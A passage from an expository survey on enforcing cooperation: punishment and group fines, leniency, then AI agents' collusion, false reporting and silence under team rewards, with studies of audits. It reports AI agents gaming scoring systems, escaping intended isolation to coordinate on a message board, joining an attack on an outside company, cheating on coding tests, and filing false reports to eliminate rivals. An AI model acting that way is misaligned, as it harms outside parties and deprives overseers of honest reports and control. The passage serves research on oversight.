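The advantage of large groups in the model comes entirely from punishment by members. With these values, the fine alone can't sustain contributions in groups of six or more. The model also uses the same q for every group size. If members of larger groups relied on one another to punish, so that the average number of punishers stayed constant, the tipping point would rise from 0.51 in groups of five to 0.74 in groups of ten. Contributors who never punish would earn more, but they can't spread in the model, so it doesn't show that a group fine solves second-order free riding.

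A group fine can even discourage reporting. A witness who calls the inspector raises her chance of paying the fine F from p to 1, so on average she loses (1 − p)F on top of the usual cost of a report. If the inspector exempts whoever reports, the witness instead saves pF on average.

Loss of access can replace a fine. Grameen Bank lent to poor borrowers who each had at least four guarantors, and if a borrower defaulted, the guarantors lost their credit too. Wang, Su and Wang (2021), in *Evolution of cooperation with joint liability*, modelled a lender who deals with borrowers one by one and stops lending after a set number of defaults. Defaulting then becomes less profitable as it spreads, because fewer defaulters get a loan to keep, whereas the group fine deters a member from defecting only while nobody else defects.

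Some borrowers in the model also punish defaulters, which lowers the punisher's payoff by up to γ in total and the defaulter's by up to β. If the lender stops lending at the first default, borrowers who repay make up more than two thirds of a large population in the long run whenever β exceeds γ. If the lender never stops, the same result requires β to exceed γ by more than four times the loan. Both conditions assume that payoffs weakly affect who gets copied. Under the replicator equation, universal default remains stable. A population that repays can resist defaulters only while enough of its members are punishers, and that share can drift while nobody defaults.

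### Paying for enforcement in advance

Members can also finance the inspector themselves through pool punishment, paying into a fund before anyone has offended, much as taxpayers support a police force. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compares this with peer punishment, in which members punish each other directly.

In their version of the public goods game, a contribution c grows by a factor r and goes to the other N − 1 players. Pool punishers also pay G into the fund, and each free rider loses B for every pool punisher in the group. An agent who becomes a pool punisher instead of a free rider, when k colleagues are pool punishers and the rest are free riders, therefore gains

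d_k = Bk − c − G

For N = 5, c = 1 and B = G = 0.7, the gains are −1.7, −1, −0.3, 0.4 and 1.1. They lie on a straight line, with a tipping point at 61 per cent.

Some members may contribute to the public good but not to the fund. Under peer punishment, these second-order free riders go unnoticed as long as everyone contributes to the public good, which causes the tie in the four-strategy game. The fund's records show who has not paid, even when everyone has contributed to the public good. If the fund fines these members too, one of them among four pool punishers saves 0.7 but loses 2.8. The free rider then earns less than the pool punishers instead of tying with them, so universal pool punishment is an ESS. If the fund doesn't fine second-order free riders, they always earn more than pool punishers and replace those punishers.

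Sigmund and colleagues also let agents opt out of the game for a fixed payoff. When agents always copy strategies with higher payoffs and rarely experiment, their formulas give the following long-run shares for a population of 100.

| | Only pool punishment available | Only peer punishment available | Both available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order free riders go unpunished | 14% pool punishers | 94% peer punishers | 95% peer punishers |
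| Second-order free riders pay fines | 100% pool punishers | 94% peer punishers | 100% pool punishers |

Fining second-order free riders makes no difference to peer punishers because they can recognise one only when someone else offends.

This stability lowers earnings even when there are no offenders. With r = 3, peer punishers then earn 2 each, while pool punishers earn 1.3 because they still pay 0.7 into the fund. The fund can survive only if pool punishers earn more than agents who opt out, who earned 1 in the simulations.

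A fund is also hard to start. When Sigmund and colleagues made the game compulsory, free riders took over, since a lone pool punisher among them loses 1.7. Letting players leave helps because groups then shrink and grow in the cycle described earlier, which gives punishers repeated chances to spread. But the model assumes nobody punishes contributors. According to *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025), when models of the optional game allow every kind of punishment, agents who opt out often punish contributors, and this protects them from invasion by cooperators.

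Even when people can leave, pool punishment rarely emerges in very large populations. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, found that a matching fund for rewards can get pool punishment started if the fund also rewards those who pay for punishment. The reward fund eventually disappears. Paying for punishment in advance can also help, because it signals that free riders will be penalized. Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues (2014), in *Sanctions as honest signals*, found that without this signal, pool punishment is stable only if second-order free riders are penalized too.

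People seem willing to accept the expense. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) offered subjects both peer and pool punishment, and most chose the pool when it also punished second-order free riders.

Institutions often forbid members from enforcing rules themselves, which can undermine cooperation if the institution doesn't deal with offenders. In simulations reported in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026), an institution that penalised agents for punishing defectors, but did not penalise the defectors, drove cooperation almost to zero, lower than it was with no institution.

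### Immunity for the first to confess

So far the inspector has had to find offenders, but competition authorities also rely on offenders to report themselves. Under a leniency programme, the first cartel member to confess and supply evidence escapes punishment, while the others pay fines.

Suppose three firms fix prices. Each earns 6 if the cartel survives, and the authority has a 20 per cent chance of discovering it anyway and fining each firm 10. A confession ends the cartel before it earns anything. Without leniency, a lone confessor gets −10, while a firm that stays silent with the others expects 6 − 2 = 4. With immunity for the first to confess, a lone confessor gets 0. If k others also confess and each is equally likely to be first, confessing instead of staying silent saves 10/(k + 1) on average. The gains from confessing are therefore

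−4, 5, 3.3

Immunity leads firms to race to confess only once they start to distrust one another. Silence is still stable, and confession spreads only if more than 26 per cent of firms already confess. A reward of more than 4 for the first confessor would remove this tipping point, because a firm would then gain by confessing even when no other firm does.

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, describe a European truck cartel that one of its members, the manufacturer MAN, revealed. Immunity spared MAN a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the European Commission fined other members €2.93 billion in 2016. The case shows that immunity can bring out a confession, but the cartel had already operated for a long time. Confessions also don't measure how many cartels the threat of betrayal prevented, because nobody can count cartels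 that never formed or never came to light. Idowu and colleagues also cite American experience in financial regulation, which suggests that paying informants a share of the fines can substantially increase the number of good tips.

Rewards and immunity can also invite abuse. Agents might take turns colluding and reporting one another to collect the reward. Colluders might also punish a defector later. For pricing algorithms, Idowu and colleagues describe a rule that guarantees the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but pays out only if the others retaliate with price cuts. If the guarantee works as intended, prices fall at once and nobody needs the payment. AI agents may also learn to collude without representing what they do as collusion, in which case they have nothing to confess.

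### A reward from the other colluders' deposits

In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a scheme for robots and other AI agents that share tasks. Every agent pays a deposit D when it joins. An agent that reports its n − 1 fellow colluders before they do any damage receives their deposits, (n − 1)D in total. Only the earliest valid report earns the reward. The reporter also puts up a second deposit, which it loses if the system's manager rejects the report.

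The required size of D comes from the most profitable collusion possible. If n colluders take all M tasks, each with a net profit of u, each colluder earns Mu/n. Reporting is more profitable if (n − 1)D exceeds this amount. The condition is strictest for two colluders, where it becomes

D > Mu/2

The proof assumes that every reporter gets the full reward, although only the first one does. The result still holds if late reporters recover their second deposits. If k other colluders report and every reporter is equally likely to be first, reporting gains nD/(k + 1) on average compared with staying silent. If nobody else reports, the gain is (n − 1)D − Mu/n. These gains are all positive, so reporting is better whatever the others do, and silence is unstable. The group also gains nothing by taking turns to collude and report, because the reward consists of its own deposits.

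The other assumptions are harder to accept. The simulations had 1,000 tasks that paid 100 each, and a deposit of 1,000. If the whole payment is profit, the theorem requires a deposit of 50,000, while an honest agent earned only about 7,000 in the simulation. A smaller deposit may be enough when collusion is less profitable, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. The required deposit would also be higher if colluders saved effort by neglecting their tasks, because the final formula leaves out that saving.

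Liu and colleagues argue that a large deposit deters false accusations, but the reward grows with the deposit too. Let e be the chance that the manager accepts a false report against j colleagues. The accuser then expects

e · jD − (1 − e)D

which is positive whenever e exceeds 1/(j + 1), whatever the value of D. To deter an agent from falsely accusing nine colleagues, the manager must wrongly accept fewer than one in ten such reports. The manager checks a report by watching whether the accused agents behave as it predicts, yet the case for the scheme rests on how hard it is to detect collusion from behaviour.

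Anonymity is another weak point. Cryptography hides the reporter among all ten agents in the simulations, but only the colluders could have known the plan, so in a colluding pair the betrayed agent knows who reported it. Larger groups could deter reports without identifying the reporter if each member deposited money with an outsider and lost it if anyone in the group reported. Like the inspector's group fine, this would deter only the first report, but the race to confess can't start without one. An agent could also make money by persuading others to collude and then reporting them.

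Liu and colleagues tested how language models respond to the scheme. Without a deposit, all the agents colluded. With output randomness at its lowest setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 2,000. At the highest setting tested, collusion fell close to zero in all the models only when the deposit reached 3,000 to 4,000. At a deposit of 1,000, removing anonymity raised DeepSeek's collusion rate from 63 to 85 per cent. These results suggest that penalties and anonymity both affect the models' behaviour, but a collusion rate of 63 per cent is far higher than it would be if the models followed a dominant strategy of reporting. In the separate simulations where the scheme restored normal task performance, the experimenters had assigned one agent to report, so those results don't show that agents would choose to report.

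### How false reports weaken a norm

A false report harms the norm because it takes away the advantage of behaving well. Suppose any report leads to the accused agent's removal, which costs it L, and a violation earns t. Honest reporters report every violation. In addition, each colleague files a false report against any given agent with probability f. A safe agent avoids removal with probability (1 − f)^(N−1). The gain from acting safely, when k colleagues are honest reporters, is

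- −t if k = 0,
- L(1 − f)^(N−1) − t if k is 1 or more.

False reports therefore multiply the deterrent by the chance that a safe agent escapes them. With t = 6 and L = 18, acting safely stops being worthwhile at a false-report rate of 42 per cent in groups of three, 11 per cent in groups of ten and 4 per cent in groups of thirty. More honest reporters don't help, since one is enough to remove a violator. If each agent makes a fixed number of false reports, however many colleagues it has, group size matters much less, and the norm fails at about one false report per agent.

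Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested such a system with language models. For 15 rounds, agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots or shared a fishery. They knew the norms, such as a ban on deceptive claims, and could report one another. In the simplest version, any report removed its target and ended that agent's rewards.

Half the agents in each run were misaligned. Ye and Steinhardt trained some of these on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. They instructed others to win at all costs, in some cases adding hints or orders to abuse the reporting system.

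The agents trained on bad advice and code broke the norms more often than the good agents, and in the marketing and chatbot environments a much larger share of their reports were false. Good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. Only misaligned agents mentioned in their reasoning using reports to eliminate competitors. In the fishery their reports were mostly accurate, probably because removing an agent that overfished protected their own catch. In the other two environments, removing any competitor was useful, whether or not it had broken a norm. Agents instructed to win at all costs filed false reports in the fishery too, and most agents there were gone within three rounds. Increasing the number of agents from 16 to 64 in the marketing and chatbot environments did not significantly change the rate of false reports.

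Ye and Steinhardt then compared four remedies.

- **Checked:** a small language model checks each report before anyone loses their place.
- **Backfire:** the same check applies, and a reporter whose report fails it is removed.
- **RepVote:** reports count in proportion to the reporter's past accuracy, and a check takes place only when enough weight has built up against an agent.
- **EscRepVote:** this works like RepVote, but each further false report damages the reporter's reputation more than the one before.

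The table shows how well each system separated agents that broke a norm from agents that never did. A score of 1 means the system did no better than removing agents at random. The first three columns cover agents trained on bad advice and code, and the last covers all 12 combinations of environment and type of misaligned agent.

| System | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery | Lowest score in 12 settings |
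|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any report removes | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

Backfire did best when agents were explicitly told to abuse the system, but it also removes honest agents that make mistakes. If the check wrongly rejects an honest report with probability e, the expected cost of reporting rises from c to c + eL. With c = 1, L = 18 and e = 0.1, the cost rises from 1 to 2.8, which gives the honest agents that the norm depends on more reason to stay silent.

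EscRepVote avoids this by reducing a false reporter's influence without removing it. It came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. After v valid and f false reports, an agent's reputation is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

where k sets the severity. With k = 3, an agent with ten valid and ten false reports has a reputation of 0.07, compared with 0.52 under RepVote, so mixing true reports with false ones no longer works.

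Over a longer period the same formula would silence honest agents. An agent that is right 95 per cent of the time has a reputation of 0.68 after 100 reports but only 0.20 after 1,000, because the penalties for its occasional mistakes keep growing. Fifteen rounds are too few to show this. The formula would also fail to silence false reporters if they could easily re-register under a new identity, since they could return to the starting reputation of 0.67 at any time.

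## Learning agents that are rewarded for silence

In most of the games so far, a successful report benefits the witnesses. But developers who train several AI agents to work together commonly give them a single team reward. If that reward depends on completing tasks, whether or not they are safe, a report that stops an unsafe task lowers every agent's reward, including the reporter's. Training can then teach the agents to stay silent even if they never agree to hide anything. Agents can also stay silent without such a reward, as some OpenAI agents did in July 2026 while others planned a hacking attack, but a team reward adds a direct incentive.

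*Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) studies a team that has already learned to stay silent about unsafe work. An auditor then begins to check agents at random and fine those who kept quiet. These audits can make universal reporting the team's best policy, but the team may still not learn to report.

### The reward for staying silent

Each task has k witnesses, and any of them can stop it by reporting, so k corresponds to the group size N of the earlier games. An agent makes one choice for all the tasks it witnesses. If every task goes through, the team earns B in total. Each silent agent's expected cost is the fine times the chance of an audit, plus any other cost of silence. These costs add up to D when everyone is silent. An audited silent agent pays the fine even if a colleague has already stopped the task, and all fines come out of the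 team reward.

Suppose that all agents share one policy, here a neural network that gives each of them the same probability p of staying silent, and that each agent then makes its own independent random draw. A task goes through only if all k witnesses stay silent, which happens with probability p^k. Each agent incurs its cost with probability p. The expected team reward is therefore

J(p) = Bp^k − Dp

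Universal reporting (p = 0) yields 0 and universal silence (p = 1) yields B − D, so reporting is better than silence when D exceeds B. Universal reporting is then also better than any mixture, because Bp^k is never larger than Bp.

But training doesn't compare the two extremes. It makes small changes to p and keeps those that raise the reward. The slope of the expected reward is

J′(p) = kBp^(k−1) − D

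At universal silence, the slope is kB − D. If D is less than kB, the slope is positive, so a slight move away from silence lowers the reward. Silence is then a local maximum, even though the team would earn more by reporting.

If B = 1, D = 1.5, k = 4 and each agent starts to report 1 per cent of the time, about 3.9 per cent of tasks have at least one reporting witness. The team loses 0.039 in completed work and saves only 0.015 in expected costs. When reports are rare, two witnesses seldom report the same task, so almost every report stops a task that would otherwise have been completed. When everyone reports, all four witnesses stop the same task, and the team loses it only once. The benefit therefore counts k times in the slope at silence but only once when universal silence is compared with universal reporting.

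Between B and kB, the slope changes sign at

p* = (D/(kB))^(1/(k−1))

which is 0.72 in the example.

| Probability of silence (p) | Expected team reward | Direction of learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | none |
| 0.9 | −0.69 | towards silence |
| 0.72 | −0.81 | none, but unstable |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | towards reporting |
| 0 | 0 | none |

A team that is silent 90 per cent of the time would have to pass through lower rewards to reach the higher reward at p = 0. Extra witnesses give more chances to stop an unsafe task once agents report, but they also make it harder for a silent team to start reporting. With eight witnesses per task instead of four, D would have to exceed 8 instead of 4.

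### The volunteer's dilemma in reverse

The gain sequence shows the same obstacle. Consider a single task worth B, with the expected cost of silence split equally among its k witnesses. If no other witness reports, a report saves the team D/k in expected costs but stops the task, so the gain is D/k − B. If another witness has already reported, the task has stopped anyway, and one more report simply saves D/k. The gains are

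D/k − B, D/k, D/k, …, D/k

or −0.625, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.375 in the example. They change sign once, from minus to plus, as long as D is below kB. Universal silence and universal reporting are therefore both stable, with a tipping point between them.

These gains are those of the volunteer's dilemma with every sign reversed, if B replaces the benefit b and D/k replaces the cost c. Here the first report lowers the team's reward and further reports raise it. The same formula gives a reporting share of 28 per cent in both games, but this share is a stable mixture in the volunteer's dilemma and a tipping point here.

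The last gain is positive whenever D is above zero, so light audits can sustain reporting in a team that already reports. With B = 1 and k = 4, a D of 0.1 is enough as long as agents report more than 71 per cent of the time. A new team that reports half the time learns to report if D exceeds 0.5. A team that has learned silence needs a D above 4, so audits can be much lighter if they start early.

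The gain sequence predicts the course of learning because the learning rule has the form of the replicator equation. Let x = 1 − p be the probability of reporting. Averaging the gains over the other witnesses' choices gives

g(x) = D/k − B(1 − x)^(k−1)

and J′(p) is −k times this. In earlier sections x was the share of agents who always report, but Peña and colleagues note that the same gain function also describes agents who all report with probability x.

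Policy-gradient methods, a common family of training methods, move a network's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. Let the parameter be the log-odds of silence, ln(p/(1 − p)). For very small steps, a version called the natural gradient, which allows for how strongly the parameter affects the probability, gives

dx/dt = k x(1 − x) g(x)

This is the replicator equation running k times as fast. The ordinary gradient gives

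dx/dt = k [x(1 − x)]² g(x)

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) likewise finds that the natural gradient reproduces the replicator equation exactly, while the ordinary gradient only resembles it. Both gradients give the same rest points and basins of attraction. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), such concepts apply directly to training several agents, because standard learning rules approach the replicator equation as their steps become very small.

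However, they differ greatly in speed. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows that the ordinary gradient's extra factor makes it slow to bring back an action that has become rare. If agents report once in 75,000 decisions, exact ordinary-gradient learning is about 75,000 times slower than the replicator equation. Audits that remove the tipping point may therefore still take a long time to work.

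Retraining one agent at a time doesn't help. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) proved in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* that when identical agents share a reward and a policy, no agent can improve on a local maximum by changing alone. In the example, one witness who switches from silence to reporting lowers the team's reward by 0.625, and two who switch lower it by 0.25. The reward rises, by 0.125, only when three of the four switch.

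### Getting one group to report first

The obstacle is smaller if the agents don't all share a policy, because some can learn to report while the others are still silent. Casheekar and Tangirala divide the agents into groups, each with its own policy, and give a step-by-step test of whether a set of audits will lead every group to report.

1. For each group, add up the benefits of the tasks its members witness. Count a task once for each of its witnesses in the group. The sum is the most that silence can be worth to the group in the slope of the reward.
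2. If a group's total expected cost of silence exceeds this sum, remove the group. Its members will learn to report whatever the others do.
3. Remove every task that those members witness, since their reports will stop it. Then recalculate the sums for the remaining groups and repeat.

If this procedure removes every group, exact gradient learning reaches universal reporting from any starting point at which no probability is exactly 0 or 1. If some groups remain and the loss from silence is below the sum for each of them, those groups stay silent when training starts close enough to universal silence. This rule covers every case except exact ties. The order of removal doesn't affect which groups remain, because removing one group never makes silence more valuable to another.

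Suppose agents 1 and 2 witness one task, agents 2 and 3 witness another, each task is worth 1, and each agent has its own policy. At first, agent 2 learns to report only if its expected loss from silence is above 2. Once agent 1 has learned to report, agent 2 gains from silence only on the second task, so an expected loss above 1 is enough. Once agent 2 also reports, any positive expected loss is enough for agent 3.

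The total cost of silence needed depends on how many witnesses of the same task share a policy. For one task worth 1 with four witnesses, the minimum is as follows.

| How the witnesses share policies | Total expected cost of silence must exceed |
|---|---|
| All four share one policy | 4 |
| Two policies with two witnesses each | 2 |
| One witness has a separate policy, three share | 1 |
| Four separate policies | 1 |

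Separating the witnesses is cheaper because the auditor must outweigh each task's benefit only in the first group that learns to report, where the benefit counts once for each witness. A single witness in that group is enough, as the third row shows. With many tasks, the required total lies between B and k times B if all agents cost the same to deter and lose nothing by staying silent except the fines. Casheekar and Tangirala also construct a family of games in which every task has one witness in each of k roles. In these games, audits that meet the condition with a fixed safety margin cost exactly k times as much for one shared policy as for one policy per role.

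The way the auditor distributes audits among the witnesses also matters. If a total expected penalty of 1.5 is split evenly among four separately trained witnesses, each faces 0.375, which is too little for any of them to start reporting. If one witness faces 1.2 and the others 0.1 each, the total is the same, but all four eventually report. They start in sequence, and until the first one reports, training can make the others more likely to stay silent, so they then take longer to start.

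### One draw for the whole team

A team can also keep a single policy and avoid the factor k by coordinating its random choices. Under a common draw, the network still sets a probability p of silence, but one random draw decides for everyone, so all agents report or all stay silent. A task then goes through with probability p instead of p^k, and the expected reward becomes

J(p) = (B − D)p

This is a straight line. If D exceeds B, every step away from silence raises the reward, and the tipping point disappears.

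A common draw also helps with legitimate tasks, which agents should complete. If silence about legitimate work isn't fined but still slightly lowers an agent's reward, the gains have the same minus-to-plus pattern, with this small loss in place of D. Universal reporting is stable here too, so a team that has learned to report everything may keep stopping good work. Under a common draw, however, silence about legitimate tasks always increases during training if the tasks' benefit exceeds the loss from silence.

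The drawback is that the team acts as a unit, so it stops all of its current tasks or none, even when only some are unsafe.

### Training silent networks

Casheekar and Tangirala tested these predictions on small neural networks with one hidden layer of 32 units. They trained the networks with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that learns from sampled rewards and limits the size of each update. PPO differs enough from exact gradient learning that the theorem doesn't cover it.

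Each of the 24 games had 64 agents, 128 tasks and a different pattern of witnesses, called a witness graph. Each task had four or eight witnesses. Every game lasted one step, so agents never responded to one another's past choices. Eight situations recurred, four in which all tasks were unsafe and four in which all were legitimate. Agents could tell the situations apart but had to learn from the rewards which ones called for reports.

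The networks first learned silence without audits, until each agent reported only about once in 75,000 decisions. They then trained under audits for about two million one-step games. In the main comparison, "witness groups" placed all witnesses of the same task in different networks, while "shuffled groups" had the same sizes and audits but random members. Each arrangement had two training runs per graph, 48 in total. A run counted as a full recovery if less than 1 per cent of unsafe tasks and at least 90 per cent of legitimate ones went through.

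| Arrangement | Unsafe tasks that went through | Full recoveries | Full recoveries with eight times the audit budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness groups | 51.20% | 9 of 48 | 44 of 48 |
| Shuffled groups | 84.79% | 0 of 48 | 45 of 48 |
| Witness groups, equal audits for every agent | 99.95% | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| A separate network for each agent | 71.33% | 0 of 48 | not run |
| One shared network | 99.99% | 0 of 48 | 35 of 48 |
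| One shared network, common draw | under 0.01% | 48 of 48 | not run |

Separating the witnesses lowered the share of unsafe tasks that went through by 33.59 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 21 to 45. Part of this advantage came from the audits, which Casheekar and Tangirala had designed for the witness groups. When they designed audits for the shuffled groups too, the advantage fell to 26 points. With twice the budget for both, it was 5 points, and the interval included zero. Eight of the nine full recoveries occurred on one type of graph, in which the witnesses of each task are neighbours on a ring. The results favour separating witnesses when audits are scarce, but they don't show that it is always worthwhile.

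The common draw did much better than any other arrangement, but the experiment doesn't show that the straight-line reward caused all of its success. When one agent in 64 reports, the team suffers only a small loss. Under a common draw, all the agents report together the first time any of them does, so the network immediately samples the reward for universal reporting. The common draw also made PPO's updates larger relative to the team's joint policy.

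The elimination test was a good guide to which runs could recover. In the arrangements where it applies, at budgets of one, two and four times the original, 174 of the 390 runs that passed the test in every unsafe situation recovered fully, and none of the 330 that failed it did. These runs also differed in other ways, so the test may not explain the whole difference. At eight times the budget, 7 of 16 runs that failed the test also recovered. In those runs D was at least 86 per cent of the level at which silence stops being a local maximum, so PPO can apparently escape silence when D is close to that level.

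At the original training budget, only 10 of the 78 runs that passed the test recovered, partly because reports were rare. PPO learned from batches of 512 games. At the start, a typical batch had an 82 per cent chance of containing no report of an unsafe task, so most updates had no example of what a report earns. In a subset of 24 runs with witness groups, training four times as long raised the number of full recoveries from 8 to 14.

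Casheekar and Tangirala saw the tipping point when they restarted networks away from near-total silence. In theory, the tipping point for a shared network in the unsafe situations was between 76 and 85 per cent silence. The shared network returned to silence in all 72 runs that restarted at 95 per cent. When restarted at 75 per cent with eight witnesses per task, it learned to report in 32 of 36 runs, but it also reported legitimate tasks. The direction of the exact gradient, summed over all eight situations, correctly predicted the outcome in 140 of 144 runs.

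### Where to audit and what to fine

In a second experiment, Casheekar and Tangirala kept the witness groups and compared ways of distributing the same audit budget on 24 new graphs. Every distribution made universal reporting the team's best policy in unsafe situations and carried the same total expected penalty for silence. With audits designed to pass the elimination test, 57 per cent of unsafe tasks got through, compared with almost 100 per cent when every agent was audited equally.

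A third set of audits followed the more conventional standard of making silence as unprofitable as possible for any coalition of agents, judged by the coalition's cost relative to the benefit of the tasks it could complete. These audits also let through almost 100 per cent. Several distributions can be equally good by this standard, and one of these that also passed the elimination test let through only 58 per cent. An auditor who checks only whether the team would be better off reporting can therefore choose audits from which the team learns nothing. But even the better audits led to full recovery in only 22 and 26 of 192 runs.

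These audits require the auditor to know which situations are unsafe and who witnessed each task, and to be able to verify that an agent stayed silent about unsafe work. When Casheekar and Tangirala designed the groups and audits from records that listed the wrong witnesses for a tenth of the tasks, the share of unsafe tasks that went through rose from 51 to 66 per cent. In practice, a silent agent may not have noticed the danger, or may claim that it hadn't. The networks faced the same eight situations throughout, so the experiments don't test whether agents can recognise a new kind of unsafe conduct.

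A different fine might avoid the obstacle. Suppose two witnesses share a policy, their task is worth 1, and silence by both leads to expected fines of 1.5 in total. If the auditor fines silence itself, the gain from reporting is −0.25 when the other witness is silent and 0.75 when the other reports, so silence is stable. If the same fines apply only when the unsafe task goes through, the gains become 0.5 and 0. Silence is no longer stable, because the first report avoids the whole fine and loses only the value of the task. A second report adds nothing, so the incentive to report weakens as reports become common, but it never reverses. Casheekar and Tangirala worked this out only for a single task where silence has no other disadvantages, and they didn't train any networks with such a fine.

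## Do AI agents report one another?

The networks in the audit game had only two actions, one of which was to report. A language-model agent has to think of reporting and find somebody to tell. In July 2026, hundreds of agents at OpenAI saw other agents attack an outside company, and none of them told a human.

### Silence on the message board

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. It intended the agents to work in isolation, and many of them had tasks that turned out to be impossible. Some found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 came to share an unsanctioned message board, where they looked for ways to trick the system that scored their work. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

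OpenAI let three outside researchers study the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their search of about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, for any agent that considered alerting humans. They found between three and six, none of which did so. According to an AI system that analysed the cases, some agents regarded reporting as outside their task, others saw no easy way to reach a human and didn't look for one, and some took their concerns to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

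The agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds, and a few held back. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. Agents sometimes restrained one another, but none brought in an outsider.

The transcripts don't support the volunteer's dilemma as an explanation for why so few agents reported. On that explanation, each agent could leave the report to someone else because there were so many witnesses. But a witness must think of reporting before leaving it to others, and more than 99 per cent of these agents gave no sign of having thought of it. Wijk and colleagues also saw little free riding in the agents' other joint work, and several agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the rest.

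A gain sequence with only negative entries fits better, meaning that an agent loses by reporting however many others report. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scoring system. Reporting would have ended that search and brought them nothing in return, whatever the others did, so silence would be stable in a group of any size. This interpretation relies on payoffs inferred from the agents' written reasoning, which may be incomplete.

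The incident is closer to a single observation of one model than to 1,200 separate decisions, because about 95 per cent of the agents ran on the same internal research model and their choices were not independent. If they had been independent, and each agent had reported with a probability of only 0.25 per cent, there would have been a 95 per cent chance of at least one report.

The count of three to six is also approximate, because the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts and took some time to notice errors it made. The remaining 5 per cent or so of the agents on the board ran on the same model.

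### Reporting during training on a team reward

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to reporting as a language model learns to work in a team. They trained teams of up to nine agents, with one agent in charge of the others. All the agents shared weights and received a reward for the team's overall result. At ten points during training, the researchers ran three scenarios that were not used for training and were partly modelled on the July incident.

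In one scenario, agents could take control away from a human committee. In another, a company asked agents acting as engineers to sign a doctored safety report. In the third, agents faced pressure from other agents to join a cyberattack. No agent took control or joined the attack, and at least 99 per cent of the engineers refused to sign at every stage of training. The agents' reporting changed much more during training than their refusals did.

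| Training step | Takeover: runs with a report | Doctored report: engineers who told the regulator | Cyberattack: runs with a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 68% | 77% |
| 165–170 | at most 7% | 36–38% | at most 3% |
| 190 | at most 7% | 68% | 0% |
| 200 | at most 7% | 53% | 0% |

The first and last columns count a run if at least one agent reported, so the rates for individual agents were lower. The takeover scenario had eight agents per run. If they chose independently, a report in 7 per cent of runs means fewer than one agent in a hundred reported.

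Unlike most agents in the July incident, these agents considered reporting. In the cyberattack scenario, they considered alerting the evaluations team in at least 97 per cent of runs up to step 180, although from step 150 they almost never alerted the team. By step 200, they considered doing so in only 70 per cent of runs.

Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded agents for telling outsiders, but their experiments don't isolate the cause. Without a reward or a penalty, reporting should drift up or down at random, as it does in the four-strategy game when nobody breaks the norm. The fall and recovery in the second scenario look like drift, but the lasting declines in the other two look more like the result of steady pressure against reporting, perhaps from a general habit of keeping problems within the team.

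However, all ten checkpoints come from one training run. Repeating each scenario 30 times makes each checkpoint's rates more reliable but can't show whether a second run would follow the same course. Zarov and colleagues also didn't train a separate model to work alone on the same tasks, so the decline may have little to do with team rewards.

### A peer that admits to cheating

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) reports a randomised experiment comparing seven models. Each team had three agents running on the same model and a fourth whose behaviour the researchers scripted. The agents worked on coding tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions, so no honest solution could pass every test. In the team chat, the scripted agent either said that it had cheated, said that it had left the faulty test failing and explained why, or posted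 nothing. The researchers told half of the 420 teams that a human auditor would review the chat.

In teams with a cheating peer, 31.0 per cent of the agents that expected an auditor mentioned the cheating in their final report to the user, compared with 29.0 per cent of those that did not, which was not a statistically significant difference. Differences between models were far larger. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported the peer in about 87 to 97 per cent of cases, and the other five models in 0 to 20 per cent. Based on the percentages, the two Claude models wrote 108 of the 126 reports.

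This was a weak test of auditing, because the auditor reviewed the chat rather than the final reports, and agents faced no penalty for staying silent. Some of the silence was also due to ignorance, since GPT-5.6 Sol submitted its work as soon as its tests passed and never read its peer's confession.

The models that reported were also the ones that behaved well. The Claude models never cheated, while each of the others cheated in at least three quarters of cases after the peer's confession. In the terms of the four-strategy game, most agents were either safe reporters or unsafe silent agents, and at most 8 per cent were second-order free riders. However, adding a sentence to a final report takes an agent almost no effort, so the experiment gave agents little reason to free-ride.

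The auditor did change what agents wrote in the chat. The instructions forbade agents to post about their own tasks, but 6.3 per cent of agents in monitored teams did so, compared with 3.2 per cent in the other teams. Most of these posts pointed out the faulty test, and some addressed a team lead. Ozer and colleagues suggest that agents treated the auditor as someone to report to. If they are right, naming a human reader could help agents like those in July that saw no way to reach a human.

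### Do agents respond to group payoffs?

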